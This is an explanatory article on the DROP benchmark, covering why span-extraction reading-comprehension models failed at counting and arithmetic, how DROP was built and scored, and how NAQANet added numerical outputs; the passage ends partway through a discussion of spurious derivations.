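# Numerical reasoning failures in reading-comprehension models: the DROP benchmark and the checking of numerical claims

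## What reading-comprehension systems could do before 2019

Reading-comprehension systems answer questions from a given passage. Numerical reasoning failures are their errors on questions that require counting, adding, subtracting or comparing things the passage mentions. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured these failures with DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs), a benchmark, or fixed set of questions with known answers used to compare systems. Discrete reasoning means operations with exact steps, such as counting or sorting. People scored about 96 out of 100 on DROP, and the best existing system scored about 33.

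By 2019, systems had matched people on the most popular reading-comprehension tests, as Dua and colleagues noted. These systems could do this and still fail at numerical reasoning because they answered questions by copying text from the passage.

### Answering by copying

The most important test was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016, *SQuAD*) paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) to write up to five questions on each of thousands of Wikipedia paragraphs and to highlight the answers. This produced 107,785 questions, almost a hundred times as many as in earlier hand-written sets and enough to train a neural network. Every answer in SQuAD is a span, a continuous stretch of words copied from the passage. For example, the answer to a question about what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity", copied from a paragraph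 in which precipitation "falls under gravity".

Span extraction is the method of answering such questions by choosing where the answer begins and where it ends. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, give a compact account of it. The network turns each word of the passage into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word, its surroundings and the question. Training also produces two further vectors, S for starts and E for ends. The model takes the dot product of S with each word's vector Tᵢ, which yields one number per word, and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

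P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

The same formula with E in place of S gives the probability that the answer ends at each word. A span from word i to word j scores S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, and the model outputs the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. For the precipitation question, the start and end probabilities should both be highest at "gravity". Training uses the correct start and end positions and adjusts the network's weights to make them more probable.

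Work on DROP often refers to three systems of this type. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced BiDAF, which compares every passage word with every question word and computes weights in both directions to show which words are relevant to each other. *QANet* (Yu, Dohan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a system of the same name that omits the recurrent networks that made BiDAF process text one word at a time, and it trains 3 to 13 times faster than recurrent models. BERT first learns from about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, largely by predicting hidden words, and then from SQuAD's questions.

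### Exact match and F1

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers that equal a reference answer once the scorer has dropped punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives credit for partial overlap. It combines precision, the share of the system's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the system's answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

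Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and the system outputs "movement of the monsoon trough". Without "the", the output has four words, two of which are in the reference, so precision is 2/4. Both reference words appear in the output, so recall is 2/2. F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the scorer keeps the best result. The final score is the average over all questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

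Partial credit for overlapping words makes much more sense for phrases than for quantities. Under ordinary F1, "12 million dollars" scores 0.67 against a reference of "16 million dollars", even though the answer is wrong. DROP's version of F1 therefore gives zero when the numbers differ.

### How systems came to match people

Rajpurkar and colleagues started with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, using hand-designed features of the text. Neural networks overtook it within months, and by the end of 2018 the best of them exceeded the human score on both measures. The neural entries below are ensembles, which combine the outputs of several trained copies of a model.

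| System | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2016 | 40.4 | 51.0 |
| BiDAF, December 2016 | 73.3 | 81.1 |
| QANet, April 2018 | 83.9 | 89.7 |
| BERT, 2018 | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| Human score, SQuAD 1.1 | 82.3 | 91.2 |

SQuAD's human score is less reliable than it looks. It comes from scoring one crowdworker's answer to each question against the other workers' answers. The workers earned $9 an hour, at a suggested pace of five questions every two minutes, and most of their mismatches were over whether to include a few inessential words. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, conclude that this method probably understates what people can do. Other methods give different figures. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival set of questions on news stories, reports a human F1 of only 80.7 on SQuAD. Jia and Liang (2017),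 in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, let three workers vote on each answer and got 92.6 on a sample of 1,000 questions. BERT's two-point lead in F1 is small compared with that spread. But by 2023 the best system was 8.3 exact-match points above the human score, so it is more useful to ask what skill the score measured.

Much of what reading-comprehension systems did before 2019 was matching. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, give the example of a passage that lists two palaces and a church, each followed by its building dates. The question asks when building took place on St. Kazimierz Church. "When" calls for a date, and the date next to the church's name is the answer, so a system can ignore the rest of the passage. They built a deliberately simple system, FastQA, and found that choosing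 an answer of the right type close to the question's words accounted for 44 of the 50 correct answers they inspected. FastQA scored 77.1 F1, against 77.3 for a single BiDAF model.

Larger counts support the result from this small sample of fifty answers. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, found that for 76.3 percent of SQuAD questions the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. They removed those questions, along with any that BiDAF could at least partly answer from the question's first two words. On the remaining 15.7 percent, BiDAF's F1 fell from 77.2 to 45.2. Part of this drop comes from the filter, which kept only questions that BiDAF had already missed when it saw just their first two words.

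Jia and Liang tested the same weakness in a different way, by adding a sentence to the passage that resembles the question without answering it. One question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and BiDAF correctly answered John Elway. After the researchers added that a quarterback named Jeff Dean "had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", BiDAF changed its answer to Jeff Dean, although neither number matches the question. With one such sentence picked at random, a single BiDAF model's F1 fell from 75.5 to 45.7, and human F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2. When the researchers picked the most damaging of several sentences for each model, average F1 across sixteen systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. None of these studies included BERT, so they explain the rise in scores up to 2018 better than they explain the last few points of that rise.

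Numbers were among the easier answers in SQuAD. The logistic regression model reached 72.1 F1 on dates and 62.5 on other numerical answers, against 51.0 overall, because a paragraph usually contains only a few dates or figures to choose between. The model could select a number from the paragraph without doing any calculation. Sugawara and colleagues checked a sample of SQuAD questions by hand and found that only one of the 45 they judged valid needed mathematics or logic, so a system could top the SQuAD rankings without being able to add.

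### Programs that run on tables

Researchers in another field, semantic parsing, had been dealing with calculation for years. Semantic parsing turns a question into a program, which a computer runs on a table or database to get the answer. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, Pasupat and Liang (2015) released WikiTableQuestions, which has 22,033 questions on 2,108 Wikipedia tables. They gave crowdworkers instructions such as "The question should require calculation", and as a result, a plain table lookup was enough for only 13.5 percent of a sample of 200 questions.

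One of the tables lists the Summer Olympics by year, city, country and number of nations. One question about it is how many more participants there were in 1900 than in the first year. The correct program fetches the number of nations from the 1900 row (24) and the first row (14), then subtracts to get 10. Another question is how many events were in Athens. The program for this one selects the rows with "Athens" in the city column and counts them to get 2, an answer that need not appear in any cell.

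The system that Pasupat and Liang built generates many candidate programs for a question, ranks them with learned weights and runs the top one. It answered 37.1 percent of the test questions correctly, on tables that were not in its training data. Part of the difficulty was weak supervision, or training on final answers without the steps that lead to them. Many wrong programs also produce the right answer. For the Athens question, a program that counts the Games with 204 participating nations also returns 2. Such a calculation is called a spurious derivation, and training on answers alone rewards it as much as the correct one. At least one candidate program gave the correct answer for 76.6 percent of test questions, but when the researchers wrote out the proper programs for a sample of 200 questions, the system's candidates included the proper one only 53.5 percent of the time.

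Dua and colleagues modelled DROP's questions on WikiTableQuestions, and remarked that the two benchmarks would be largely the same if DROP's paragraphs came as tables. But a table already has a row for each event and a labelled column for each quantity, whereas a system reading prose must work out that structure from the text.

### What a numerical question demands

An invented report of an American football game shows what a system still has to do when there is no table. A field goal is a kick through the goalposts, and its length is the distance of the kick in yards.

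> Ortiz opened the scoring with a 28-yard field goal. Hale answered with a 51-yard field goal before halftime, and Ortiz won the game with a 43-yard field goal in the final minute.

The answer to "How many yards longer was the longest field goal than the shortest?" is 51 − 28 = 23, and a system can get it wrong in four separate ways.

A system has to find every relevant mention. The game report uses the words "field goal" only once, so a system that matches words may miss Hale's kick, which is described only as a reply "from 51 yards". It would then subtract 28 from 43 and answer 15. Training on SQuAD gave systems little practice in this, since one well-matched sentence was usually enough to answer a question.

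The system has to infer the operation from the question's phrase "how many yards longer", because the passage doesn't mention subtraction. A system that misreads the phrase may add the two lengths and get 79.

To pick out the longest and shortest kicks, a model must rank 28 below 43 and 43 below 51. This ability to represent the size and order of numbers is called numeracy. A neural network does not have it automatically, because it handles "51" as a vector, like any other word. If the model ranks 43 as the smallest of the three, it subtracts 43 from 51 and answers 8 instead of 23.

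The system also has to do the arithmetic correctly. It can choose the right two numbers and the right operation but still subtract incorrectly and answer 33.

A span-extraction model cannot answer the seemingly simpler question "How many field goals did the teams kick?" The answer is 3, but the model can only select a start and end position in the passage, and the passage contains neither "3" nor "three". Training on this question cannot help, because there is no correct start or end position to make more probable. The model can still answer "How many yards was Hale's field goal?" because it can copy that number from the passage.

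Real passages present the same obstacle. In DROP's training set, 45 percent of the questions have no answer that a model could copy from the passage. *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from DROP in which the passage lists census figures of 218,590 people and 79,667 households. The question asks how many more people there are than households, and the answer, 138,923, is not in the text. Models can also fail when the answer is in the passage. In a passage about a game between Denver and Carolina, John Kasay makes three field goals and Matt Prater makes one. The question asks which kicker made the most, which requires counting each kicker's field goals, and BiDAF incorrectly chose Prater.

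Claim verification means judging whether evidence supports or refutes a statement. When the statement depends on numbers, as in "Ortiz kicked more field goals than Hale", the system faces the same four demands, but it outputs a verdict on the statement instead of an answer to a question.

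## How DROP was built and scored

Dua and colleagues searched Wikipedia for passages that narrate a series of events and contain many numbers, because in trial runs these were the easiest to write complicated questions about. Reports of National Football League (NFL) games and history articles worked particularly well. The researchers also sampled from any other Wikipedia passages with at least twenty numbers, and ended up with about 7,000 passages of roughly 200 words each.

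### How workers wrote the questions

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, wrote the questions. Each task showed a worker five passages and asked for at least 12 questions in total, about any of them. The instructions gave sample questions that involved adding or subtracting, finding a minimum or maximum, counting, selecting and comparing. A task paid $5 and took up to half an hour. Dua and colleagues first opened the work to everyone on the site in the United States, then gradually narrowed it to the workers who did it well. The collection cost about $60,000, including later checks, or 62 cents per question.

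BiDAF ran on a server while the workers wrote, and they could submit only questions that it got wrong, a method called adversarial collection. Stronger systems existed by then, but BiDAF was easy to run as a live service. One passage, on the war in Croatia, dates the capture of the village of Nos Kalik to 2 March 1992 and mentions a battlegroup that the Yugoslav army formed to counterattack the next day. A worker asked for the date of the battlegroup. BiDAF copied "2 March 1992" from the passage, so the worker could submit the question, with 3 March 1992 as its answer.

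Workers answered their own questions, and each answer had to be a number, a date, or one or more spans. A span could come from the question as well as the passage, as in "Where did Charles travel to first, Castile or Barcelona?" A number was allowed only if the question named the unit, as in "How many yards", so the answer could be "23" and nobody had to decide whether "23 yards" was also correct. *Easy, Reproducible and Quality-Controlled Data Collection with Crowdaq* (2020), which describes how to rebuild DROP's task on another platform, adds that the original interface accepted numbers only for "how many" questions and stopped workers from repeating a question within a task. These limits made automatic scoring much simpler but excluded questions that call for an explanation.

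### Second opinions and the size of the dataset

DROP has three parts. Researchers train models on the training questions, compare versions of a model on the development questions, and compute the final score on the test questions. Dua and colleagues split the dataset at random by passage, so no test passage appears in the training set.

| Part | Passages | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,565 | 77,409 |
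| Development | 582 | 9,536 |
| Test | 588 | 9,622 |
| Total | 6,735 | 96,567 |

The abstract in the conference proceedings gives an earlier count of 55,000 questions, along with different scores for the systems.

For every development and test question, the researchers collected at least two more answers from other workers. These workers could also mark a question as invalid, which happened for 0.7 percent of the data, and the researchers removed those questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

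κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between workers had an overall kappa of 0.74, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.81 for numbers, 0.65 for dates and 0.62 for spans. The lower agreement on spans than on numbers is understandable, because two workers who have the same phrase in mind can easily copy slightly different words, while a count has only one correct value. DROP's reference answers are therefore most dependable for numerical questions, the benchmark's main focus.

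For years, researchers submitted their systems' test answers to a public ranking run by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 announced on its *Leaderboards* site that it would archive the site in mid-May 2025 and stop accepting submissions then. Newer results are usually for the development questions, which anyone can download.

### What the questions ask for

Dua and colleagues labelled 350 questions by hand with the operations needed to answer them.

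| Operation | Share of the 350 questions |
|---|---|
| Subtraction | 28.8% |
| Selection | 19.4% |
| Comparison | 18.2% |
| Counting | 16.5% |
| Addition | 11.7% |
| Sorting | 11.7% |
| Other | 6.8% |
| Answer with several spans | 6.0% |
| Working out what a pronoun or description refers to | 3.7% |
| Other arithmetic | 3.2% |

The shares add up to 126 percent because one question can need several operations.

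A typical subtraction question is how many more dollars a painting sold for than its high estimate. The passage says it sold for $16.3 million, "well above its $12 million high estimate", so the answer is 4,300,000. BiDAF copied "$16.3 million". Another passage describes a religious movement that had about 60,000 adherents and later lost about 75 percent of them. Finding how many were left requires subtracting 75 percent of 60,000, which leaves 15,000, but BiDAF answered 60,000.

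A single question can require several operations. One example concerns the Scottish nobleman James Douglas, who married Elizabeth, an earl's daughter, and succeeded to her father's title in 1553. The question asks how many years after the marriage he succeeded to the title. A system must work out that "he" in the sentence about the marriage is Douglas, find both dates and subtract. The reference answer is 10, although the passage only says that the marriage took place "before 1543".

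Some questions need no calculation, such as one that asks what "AFR" stands for in a passage that begins "This Annual Financial Report". The worker could submit it because BiDAF got it wrong, but a better span-extraction model could copy the answer from the passage. Selection questions can be almost as direct. One asks whether Ivan Boyd or Don Mueller was the professor who helped produce a play, and the passage names Mueller. Numbers still make up 66.1 percent of the answers in the training set, compared with 12.2 percent for people's names and 1.5 percent for dates.

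### How DROP F1 works

DROP uses the same two measures as SQuAD, exact match and F1, but changes F1 to handle numbers and multi-part answers.

The scorer first cleans up the reference and the system's output, in steps described by Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*. This ranking of language models briefly included DROP in 2023, before a fault in the scoring code came to light. The code splits the text at spaces and hyphens, removes punctuation and articles, and rewrites every numeral as a decimal, so "10" and "10.0" count as the same answer. It does not convert number words, so "ten" does not match "10". The scorer then turns each span into a set of words and computes precision, recall and F1 from the words that the two sets share.

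Suppose the reference is "43-yard field goal" and the system outputs "28-yard field goal". After the clean-up, each has four words and three of them match, so precision and recall are both 3/4 and ordinary F1 is 0.75. DROP F1 is 0 because the numbers differ. The output "field goal" also gets 0 because it leaves out the number. When both the reference and the output are bare numbers, as they usually are when a question requires a calculation, the score can only be 0 or 1.

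In practice the number check is a little looser than this, because it requires only one number in common. If the reference is "3 March 1992" and BiDAF outputs "2 March 1992", the shared year is enough to pass. Two of the three words match, so the wrong date earns an F1 of 0.67. Few of the answers are dates, so this has little effect on a system's overall score. The code for the check survives in *tatqa_metric.py*, a script adapted from DROP's scorer for TAT-QA, a later benchmark on financial tables and text. TAT-QA leaves the check switched off.

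**Several spans.** One passage gives the number of civilians killed in three places, and the question asks which villages they were. The reference has three spans: Kavadarci, Negotino and Vatasha. The scorer pairs each output span with at most one reference span, choosing the pairs that give the highest total, and then divides by the length of the longer list:

DROP F1 = (sum of F1 over the matched pairs) / max(number of reference spans, number of output spans)

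A system that outputs only "Kavadarci" and "Negotino" scores (1 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. If it outputs all three villages and a fourth, it scores 3/4. BiDAF, which could output only one span, gave "Negotino and 40 in Vatasha". Its best match is either of the two villages it contains, with a precision of 1/5 and a recall of 1, so the F1 is 0.33. Dividing by three gives 0.11. Exact match is 0 in all three cases because it requires the complete list with nothing extra.

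When a question has several reference answers, the scorer keeps the best result, as in SQuAD. One of Dua and colleagues' development questions is who scored the first touchdown of a game between the Oakland Raiders and the Houston Texans. The quarterback JaMarcus Russell threw the pass and Chaz Schilens caught it. Football statistics credit the catcher, but one worker answered Schilens and another answered Russell, so either name gets full marks. Keeping the best result protects a system from one worker's odd choice of words, but it also means that one worker's mistake can make a wrong answer count as right.

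### Where the human score comes from

To measure human performance, the researchers who built DROP answered 560 of the test questions themselves. They scored 94.1 on exact match and 96.4 on F1.

These scores come from experts who had designed the task and knew what sort of answer it expected, so they are not directly comparable with SQuAD's human score, which came from crowdworkers. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the method can matter. It collected SQuAD-style questions that BiDAF could not answer, and scored one randomly chosen non-expert against the person who wrote each question. Human F1 was only 78.5. Expertise does not explain the whole 18-point gap with DROP's human score, because the answers in *Beat the AI* were phrases, which leave more room for disagreement than DROP's numbers.

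A score of 96.4 is a reasonable estimate of the best a careful reader could do. With 560 questions, chance could shift the exact-match figure by about two points in either direction. That hardly matters when comparing humans with a system that scores 33, but a lead of one or two points over the human score would mean little.

### What the BiDAF filter ensures

The filter ensured that one particular copy of BiDAF could not answer the questions. Bartolo and colleagues collected their own questions against a copy of BiDAF, then retrained the system on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The original copy scored 0 exact match on their development questions and the retrained copies averaged 10.7, so some of the questions had got through because of chance effects in one training run.

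Stronger models recovered far more. RoBERTa, a version of BERT pre-trained for longer on more text, was trained on SQuAD and all the adversarial questions in the study. It then reached 74.1 F1 on the BiDAF-filtered test questions, close to the non-expert score of 78.5. A filter built on a weak model can therefore leave many questions that a better span-extraction model answers without any new ability.

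The BiDAF filter also affected fewer of DROP's questions than it seems. BiDAF could not answer the 45 percent of training questions whose answers cannot be copied from the passage, so the filter removed none of that kind. Among the rest, it rejected questions that BiDAF could answer by matching words. Bartolo and colleagues make the related point that DROP's fixed answer types limited what workers could learn by probing the model.

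Their results also give some reason to think that the filter selected for more than BiDAF's particular weaknesses. They tested models on DROP questions whose answer is a single span from the passage. RoBERTa scored 39.4 F1 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions and 55.4 after training on 10,000 questions written to beat BiDAF. Training on questions written to beat RoBERTa also raised the score, to 51.2, so the benefit did not depend on using BiDAF in both datasets. Part of what makes filtered questions hard seems to be shared across datasets, and stronger models can learn it.

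Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested the method in a randomized study. They gave the same Wikipedia passages to three groups of workers. One group tried to fool BERT, another a similar model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. The adversarial questions needed numerical reasoning more often, which suggests that workers looking for a model's weak points find this one without being told. Models trained on the adversarial questions did better on other adversarial datasets, but usually worse on twelve other reading-comprehension datasets. DROP's filter therefore probably pushed workers further towards the intended kind of question, but also made the collection less like the questions people ordinarily ask.

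Four of DROP's six authors later co-wrote *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), which presents new test questions for ten datasets, including DROP. The team wrote these questions without using a model as a filter, because filtering with a model can bias a dataset towards that model's particular failures.

### How narrow the passages are

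DROP's passages had to contain at least twenty numbers, a rule that favoured a few kinds of writing. Gardner and colleagues name football reports, census results and summaries of wars as the main sources. Census articles are full of figures, so the rule would pick up many of them. Splitting the data by passage keeps any one passage from appearing in both the training and test sets, but both sets still contain the same kinds of writing. A model tested on one football report has already trained on many others, which use the same vocabulary of quarters, yards and field goals and often come with similar questions.

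The topics also differ in difficulty. Gardner and colleagues found that questions on football passages often had several steps, such as finding the first and last touchdowns and then subtracting their lengths, while questions on other passages did not. Much of DROP's evidence about multi-step reasoning therefore comes from football reports. Workers also fell into habits across all the topics, and some of these give models shortcuts to the answer.

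Football reports were a practical choice because they mention many events of the same type, each with a player, a time and a distance, so a worker can write a dozen different questions from one paragraph. But a high score on DROP is good evidence only of how well a model reads paragraphs like these, and much weaker evidence of how well it reads a medical trial report or a company's accounts.

### Arithmetic as a test of reading

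Dua and colleagues mainly wanted to test how well a system understands a paragraph. They used calculation because it is hard to get the right result without working out who did what, when and how much. The arithmetic is nearly always easy, so the difficulty is in finding the right numbers. In a sample of questions, the researchers marked the pieces of text needed for each answer and found an average of 2.18 pieces, 26 words apart. One question in five needed at least three.

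This reasoning supports letting a model use a calculator on DROP, since the calculator does none of the reading. It is less helpful for interpreting a wrong answer, because workers recorded only the final result. If a system answers 15 instead of 23, the dataset does not show whether it missed a field goal or subtracted badly. Without recorded steps, models also have to learn from weak supervision, as they do with questions about tables.

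## Why the first systems failed, and the first model built for numbers

In 2019 Dua and colleagues tested ten systems on DROP, ranging from simple guessing rules to BERT. BERT did best, with 32.7 F1 on the test questions. They then built NAQANet, which could do limited counting, addition and subtraction, and it scored 47.0 F1.

| System | Exact match | DROP F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answers | 0.1 | 1.4 |
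| QANet, passage only | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| QANet, question only | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Semantic parser, open information extraction | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| Semantic parser, syntactic dependencies | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| Semantic parser, semantic role labelling | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| BiDAF | 24.8 | 27.5 |
| QANet | 25.5 | 28.4 |
| QANet with ELMo | 27.1 | 29.7 |
| BERT | 29.5 | 32.7 |
| NAQANet | 44.1 | 47.0 |
| Human score | 94.1 | 96.4 |

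The first three rows are heuristic baselines, which show how well a system can score without reading properly. One guesses the most common answers to training questions that start with the same word. The other two are copies of QANet that receive only the passage or only the question. Their low scores suggest that DROP has few shortcuts, but this is weak evidence for numerical questions, because the QANet copies could only output spans. They could not learn a shortcut such as answering "2" whenever a question begins "How many field goals".

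BiDAF, QANet and BERT are span-extraction systems that had done well on SQuAD. ELMo, in the row between them, is an earlier method of pre-training word vectors that depend on context. Stronger systems scored higher on DROP, but not by much. BERT outscored BiDAF by about 12 F1 points on SQuAD but only 5 on DROP.

### Where BERT lost its points

BERT scored 33.4 on the development questions, close to its test score, and Dua and colleagues broke that score down by answer type. Multiplying each type's score by its share of the questions gives the points it added to the total. The last column shows the points BERT missed on each type, weighted in the same way.

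| Answer | Share of questions | BERT's F1 | Points added | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 61.9% | 14.8 | 9.2 | 52.8 |
| Single span | 31.7% | 70.1 | 22.2 | 9.5 |
| Several spans | 4.8% | 25.0 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Date | 1.6% | 42.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Number questions account for about four-fifths of the shortfall. If BERT had done as well on them as on single-span questions, its overall score would have been about 67, roughly double its actual score but still far below the human score. Even on single-span questions, BERT scored 70.1, well below the 93.2 it reached on SQuAD. Many of DROP's span questions also need a comparison or a count.

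BERT scored low on numbers mainly because it had no way to output most of them. Dua and colleagues trained the span-extraction systems without the 45 percent of questions whose answers cannot be copied from the passage, which left about 42,600 training questions. The development and test sets still contained questions of the excluded kind, and the systems almost always got these wrong because they could only copy text from the passage.

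But BERT also missed many numbers that it could have copied. Numbers make up 66 percent of the training answers, so even if all the uncopyable answers are numbers, about a third of the number answers appear in the passage. BERT got 14.5 percent of the development set's number questions exactly right, less than half that share. Some of the matches are accidental, though. If the answer to a counting question is 3 and the passage mentions a 3-yard run, the "3" counts as a match, but a system has no good reason to choose it.

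### Why the semantic parsers did worse

The semantic parsers could calculate, but they scored about 11 F1, barely above the copy of QANet that was not given the passage. Dua and colleagues used a parser designed for WikiTableQuestions. It needs a table to run its programs on, and DROP has no tables, so they first had to extract one from each passage.

They tried three standard extraction methods. Syntactic dependency parsing identifies the grammatical links between words, such as that between a verb and its subject. Open information extraction pulls out short statements that connect a verb with the phrases around it. Semantic role labelling marks who did what to whom. With each method, a row of the table holds one verb or similar word and its associated phrases, and the columns are the roles these phrases play.

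For example, from the sentence "Ortiz opened the scoring with a 28-yard field goal" in the invented football report above, such a method might produce a row for "opened", with "Ortiz" in one column, "the scoring" in another and "with a 28-yard field goal" in a third. The table has no columns for the length of a kick or the type of play, both of which a person making a table of the game would include.

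Dua and colleagues inspected the tables that semantic role labelling, the best of the three methods, produced for 60 questions. Only 25 percent contained the information needed for the answer, so no parser could have answered the other questions properly, however good its programs were.

The missing facts also hurt training. Because DROP records only final answers, the researchers had to search for programs that produced the right answer and train the parser on those. With either syntactic dependencies or semantic role labelling, the search found at least one such program for 34 percent of the training questions. With open information extraction, it found one for 25 percent. The parser learned nothing from the remaining questions.

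Most of the programs that the search did find were spurious, reaching the right answer only by coincidence. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, give an example from a table of an athlete's races. The question asks where the last first-place finish occurred, and the answer is Thailand. One program ignores finishing positions and picks the row with the longest time, which happens to be the Thailand race. It would fail if the times in the table changed. Pasupat and Liang therefore cleaned up their training data by altering the tables, paying crowdworkers to answer the questions again, and discarding programs whose answers no longer matched the workers'. This removed 92.1 percent of the spurious programs.

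DROP's parsers had no such filter. In a sample of 60 questions, Dua and colleagues found that only 8 had any program that reflected the question's meaning. A parser trained on the other 52 mostly learns coincidences, which do not carry over to new passages.

### Four ways to answer

NAQANet, short for numerically-aware QANet, avoids the table altogether. It reads the passage and question as QANet does and changes only the last stage, where the model produces its answer. QANet can output only passage spans, while NAQANet has four types of output:

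- a span from the passage;
- a span from the question, for questions that name the possible answers;
- a count from 0 to 9;
- an arithmetic expression that adds or subtracts numbers from the passage.

The model first chooses among these types. To do so, it makes a summary vector of the passage, h_P, by taking a weighted average of the passage's word vectors, with weights that it learns to set. It makes a summary of the question, h_Q, in the same way. A small neural network, written f below, turns the two summaries into four scores, and the softmax function, the same formula that span extraction uses for start and end positions, converts the scores into probabilities:

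P(type) = softmax(f(h_P, h_Q))

Each type then has its own small network. The two span outputs give probabilities for a start and an end position, as before. The count output is a choice among ten options:

P(count) = softmax(f(h_P))

The model counts only in a loose sense. To answer "How many field goals did the teams kick?", it picks one of ten labels based on the passage's summary vector, much as another model might label a review positive or negative, instead of listing the kicks and counting them. It cannot answer 10 or more this way, and its choice doesn't show which events it included.

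For arithmetic, a simple program first finds all the numbers in the passage. The model then assigns each number a plus, a minus or a zero, using that number's vector nᵢ, which depends on the words around it:

P(signᵢ) = softmax(f(nᵢ))

Finally, ordinary code multiplies each number vᵢ by its sign sᵢ, which is +1, −1 or 0, and adds up the results:

answer = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + s_N v_N

A zero drops a number from the sum, so most numbers in a passage should be assigned zero. The neural network reads the passage, and the code then calculates the sum without error.

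### A subtraction question, step by step

The football report has three numbers, 28, 51 and 43, and the question is how many yards longer the longest field goal was than the shortest. Suppose that NAQANet gives the arithmetic type a probability of 0.9 and gives the signs these probabilities, which are invented for the illustration:

| Number | Plus | Minus | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
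| 51 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 43 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Arithmetic is the most likely type, so the model uses that output and takes the most likely sign for each number. The code computes −28 + 51 + 0 × 43 = 23, the correct answer. The probability of this set of signs is 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.61. Including the 0.9 probability of the arithmetic type gives 0.9 × 0.61, or about 0.55.

This design removes the last of the four demands that a numerical question makes, doing the arithmetic correctly. The model still has to find the relevant numbers and infer the operation, and it may also have to know how large the numbers are. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a passage that dates one Super Bowl to 1997 and a later one to 2003. If the question asks how many years apart they were, the model can put a plus on the number beside the later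 game's name and a minus on the other without knowing that 2003 is more than 1997. The field-goal question is harder because the model can only tell which kick was the longest by comparing the sizes of the numbers. The same researchers later stress-tested NAQANet on questions of that kind.

The model chooses each sign separately, which can produce an impossible answer. Andor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Giving BERT a Calculator*, asked NAQANet how many more Chinese than European nationals live in Bangkok. The passage gives 55,893 and 48,341 respectively, so the answer is 7,552. NAQANet gave 55,893 a minus sign and every other number a zero, and answered −55,893. Each sign may have looked reasonable by itself, but the model didn't check whether the whole expression made sense.

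Even with perfect signs, NAQANet cannot answer some other questions. It cannot multiply, so it cannot work out 75 percent of 60,000. It also cannot subtract from a number that the passage leaves out. If a passage says that 12.6 percent of a country's population lives in Bangkok, the share living elsewhere is 100 − 12.6, but the 100 is not in the text. Andor and colleagues calculated that single spans, the numbers 0 to 9, and sums and differences of two numbers could exactly match 80.0 percent of the development answers. Allowing the model to subtract a number from 100 raised this to 88.8 percent.

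NAQANet's exact-match score on the development set was 46.2, so most of its errors came from selecting the wrong answer when it could in principle have produced the right one.

### Training without worked solutions

DROP's training data gives an answer such as "4" but does not show which of the four output types produces it, or which numbers to use. Dua and colleagues therefore searched for every derivation that reaches the reference answer: every matching span in the passage or question, the matching count if the answer is between 0 and 9, and every matching sum or difference. Training then raises the total probability of all of them. If Z is the set of derivations that reach the answer, the quantity to minimise is

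loss = −log Σ P(z | passage, question), summed over every z in Z

where P(z) is the probability of the output type multiplied by the probability of the particular span, count or set of signs. The sum is called the marginal likelihood of the answer. It lets the model learn from an answer without anyone having to decide which derivation is correct. Dua and colleagues also used it for the span-extraction systems, summing over every place where the answer's text occurs in the passage.

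The search covered only sums and differences of two numbers. With three possible signs for each number, a passage with 20 numbers has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sets of signs. It has only 190 pairs of numbers, each with four combinations of plus and minus, so a search limited to pairs checks 760 expressions. Dua and colleagues gave two reasons for the limit: the size of the full search, and noise, because longer expressions offer many more ways to reach the right answer by accident. The restriction made little difference, since Andor and colleagues found that adding sums of three numbers increased their system's coverage by only 1.4 percentage points.

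NAQANet can't output more than one span, so Dua and colleagues' data-loading code treats each span of a multi-part answer, and each word of a date, as correct by itself. This lets the model learn something from these questions, but also trains it to give incomplete answers.

### How spurious derivations get in

Even two-number sums often reach the right answer by accident. Min, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, give an example from a game between the Tennessee Titans and the Kansas City Chiefs. The question asks how many yards longer Rob Bironas's longest field goal was than John Carney's only one. Bironas's longest was 40 yards and Carney's was 36, so the answer is 4. The search for derivations also finds these:

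- 41 − 37, the length of a touchdown pass minus the length of one of Bironas's shorter field goals;
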